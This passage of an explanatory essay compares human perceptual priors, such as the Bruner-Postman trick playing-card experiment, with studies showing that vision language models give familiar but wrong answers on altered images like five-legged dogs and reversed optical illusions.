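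Even an ideal observer would show some of the gap between normal and trick cards. On a normal card, the shape implies the colour, so a student who glimpses only the shape and the number can name the card. The same inference gives the wrong answer on a trick card. Bruner and Postman describe the students as resisting the unexpected, but Horner and Tung (2011) re-examined the experiment in *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn* and concluded that the findings are "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, quotes this conclusion and lists their result as mixed.

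### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Vision language models accept images as well as text. In a typical design, a vision encoder converts the image into activation vectors, which a language model processes together with the text. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of familiar subjects, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe. They then asked models neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

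The study tested five models released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered without extended reasoning. All five scored 100% on a set of unaltered pictures. On the main test, they averaged 17.05% correct and gave the familiar but wrong answer 75.70% of the time. Those answers made up 91% of their errors.

| Images | Correct | Wrong familiar answer |
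|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Altered logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chessboards with a piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions, half of them unaltered | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids with one odd cell | 22.4% | 43.5% |

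The average includes unaltered illusions, for which the familiar answer is right. Accuracy was 23.74% on the altered illusions alone and averaged 11.4% across the six counting tasks. The errors on the grids need a different explanation, because Vo and colleagues invented the grids and the models had not learned a familiar count for them. The "familiar" answer for a grid is the number that would continue the pattern in the surrounding cells, so the error looks more like in-context priming than an effect of training frequency.

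The models' errors on animals don't seem to come from a failure to detect the extra leg. A simple classifier trained on the activations of vision encoders determined the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. Outsiders can't access the encoders of the five commercial models, so this evidence presumably comes from other models.

Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21.09 percentage points, to 38.14%, and reduced wrong familiar answers by 40.58 points. The background therefore contributes a lot to the familiar answer. However, other wrong answers replaced about half of the familiar answers that disappeared, so the models still had trouble counting without the background.

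In o3, o4-mini and Grok 4, accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then fell, while the share of familiar answers kept decreasing. The fall in accuracy is weak evidence that too much reasoning causes errors, because the models determined how much to write and may have written the most on the hardest questions. o3 used no reasoning tokens in 36.1% of its answers.

People with limited time to look at the pictures scored between about 45% and 96%. Even the lower figure is well above the models' average, but it shows that the task is not always easy at a glance.

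### Counting errors in newer models

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made a larger set of matched pairs, with 554 altered images and their normal versions. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, with extended reasoning off in the main test. Average accuracy was 91.6% on normal images and 49.5% on altered ones. In 77% of the errors on altered images, the model gave the familiar count. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right.

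Accuracy was much higher than in the earlier study, but the images and questions also differ, so we can't tell how much the models have improved. The models still averaged 46.8% when they had to write the number themselves, so the multiple-choice format is not the main reason for the higher accuracy.

The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the familiar count for 64–67% of images with parts removed and 22–36% of images with parts added. This may be because an extra tail adds a visible feature to detect, while a missing leg does not.

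The majority answer of 25 people, who saw each image for a few seconds, was right for 98.9% of normal images and 97.5% of altered ones. A majority can be much more accurate than one person. If each person were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The figures show that the pictures are clear enough for a group to agree on, but they don't measure how often an individual makes a mistake.

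Several changes helped the models only slightly. Warning them that some images were digitally altered raised average accuracy on altered images by 4.3 percentage points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also raised it by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the subject contributes to the error. Extended reasoning raised it by 3.8 points in the four open models where it was tested.

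The researchers also found that in Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the relevant part of the image was 35.2% higher before correct answers than before wrong ones. They then doubled or tripled that region's weight in some of the attention heads of 14 open models, before the weights were rescaled to add up to one. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points with the best of 12 settings for each model. Too little attention to the region therefore seems to cause some of the errors, but this intervention corrected few of them.

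### False illusions

Optical illusions provide another way to separate seeing from remembering. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. If someone redraws the figure with lines of different lengths, a person sees and reports the difference. A model that recognises the figure may instead give the famous explanation that the lines are equal.

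*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested eight models on ten such false illusions, including an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The three leading models in the test, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of the false illusions as real ones, and all or nearly all of them when the prompt called the picture a visual illusion. They sometimes also reported illusions in simple control pictures. The other five models were less consistent and made many errors on all kinds of image, so their answers are weak evidence about recall. The study shows that the error exists, but ten pictures of each kind are too few to estimate how common it is.

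In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 27 classic illusions. A model got credit only if it answered correctly both when asked whether two things were the same and when asked whether they were different. GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on versions in which the true answer was reversed. With the surrounding illusion pattern removed from both, it scored 96.55% and 52.24%. Some of the differences were therefore hard for it to see even without the pattern, but its score dropped about twice as much when the famous pattern was present. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, scored 45.52% on the original illusions and 50.66% on the reversed ones.

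A prompt telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on reversed size illusions by 63.97 points but lowered it on the originals by 84.30 points. The model seems to have switched from mostly answering that the sizes were equal to mostly answering that they differed. Testing only the reversed images would have made the prompt look like a fix.

Newer models do better on at least some questions. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026 on new drawings of 25 illusions. When the prompt asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, Sonnet 5.5 gave the illusory answer in less than 1% of cases, with or without extended reasoning. But a model could also pass this test by recalling that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal, because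 they were equal in Watanabe's drawings too. Sonnet 5.5 detected a real 10% difference at least 99% of the time in drawings without the arrowheads or other misleading elements, but the study did not test real differences with those elements present, which is where GPT-5 had failed.

The models gave the illusory answers again when the prompt asked how the picture looked, even after it had stated the truth. Reversing the misleading elements usually reversed the answers as well, so the models were not just repeating one memorized phrase. But for a few figures, they gave the illusory answer to almost every control image too. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs create the appearance of a triangle. The models reported a triangle in at least 90% of the control images, where the notches faced outwards. Watanabe concludes that the models may be responding to the stimulus or may have learned how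 people describe such figures, and that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Which similarities hold up

Frogs' cells and models' internal features both respond to anything with the right properties, even if it is not the thing that usually has them. Researchers have tested part of this parallel and found that strengthening or suppressing a feature can change a model's answer, and that hiding an altered object's familiar surroundings makes models give the familiar answer less often. But none of these studies identified a feature that responds to "dog" and showed that it causes the answer "four legs", so the frog is still only an analogy for the counting error.

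Some results also support the idea that a prior outweighs weak evidence. For example, GPT-4 produced famous lines when it could barely decode a rare cipher. A closer parallel to the motion studies would vary the strength of the evidence while keeping the familiar answer the same. The illusion study by Sun and colleagues varied the size of the visual change over ten levels, but its descriptions of the results conflict. In one passage, GPT-5's accuracy is 0–5% throughout, while in another, the accuracy of OpenAI's leading models falls from 45–55% to 2–8% as the change grows. A more visible change didn't help these models in either description, although it should help an observer who weighs evidence against a prior. Accuracy also fell in the images without the illusion pattern, so something other than the prior may have made the larger changes harder.

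### Where people and models differ

The students in the card experiment made most of their errors when they saw a card for only a fraction of a second. The models had the whole picture available while they answered, and the encoder results suggest that their activations contained the number of legs. Models therefore differ from people in ignoring clear evidence, and researchers have tested this difference by giving both the same pictures. But people sometimes ignore clear evidence too. A few students misread trick cards even after a full second, and people still see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal after measuring them, though they can then say that the lines are equal.

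The frequencies behind the errors also have different sources. The human prior for orientation matches the edges in natural scenes, and evolution presumably shaped the frog's detectors. A model's training text and images reflect what people chose to write about and photograph. Pairs of unequal lines are common in the world, but text about the Müller-Lyer figure nearly always explains that its lines are equal. None of the image studies counted such statements in the training data, so they did not establish a match like the one Girshick and colleagues found between the human prior and natural scenes. Training frequency plausibly causes the familiar counts, but this is still an inference.

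A person who senses that something is wrong with a picture can look again. A typical vision language model encodes the picture once and reasons from the same activations, unless the system can crop or enlarge the image. Vo and colleagues found that asking models to check their answers helped only slightly. Giving o4-mini tools for manipulating the image raised its accuracy from 23.18% to 25.08%, but it used them on only 29.66% of the questions. Accuracy was higher when the model spent longer using the tools, so looking again may help models too.

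The largest difference between people and models may be in how they learn from surprise. The students became much faster at recognising trick cards within a single session. When Vo and colleagues put examples of altered animals in the prompt, the models did not get better at counting the legs, and some reasoning models questioned whether the examples were valid. The experiments are not equivalent, because the students had to work out each trick card themselves, while the models received the examples with their answers. The inverse frequency effect in structural priming also suggests that models can adjust to surprising material in a prompt, even though a few examples were not enough in this case.
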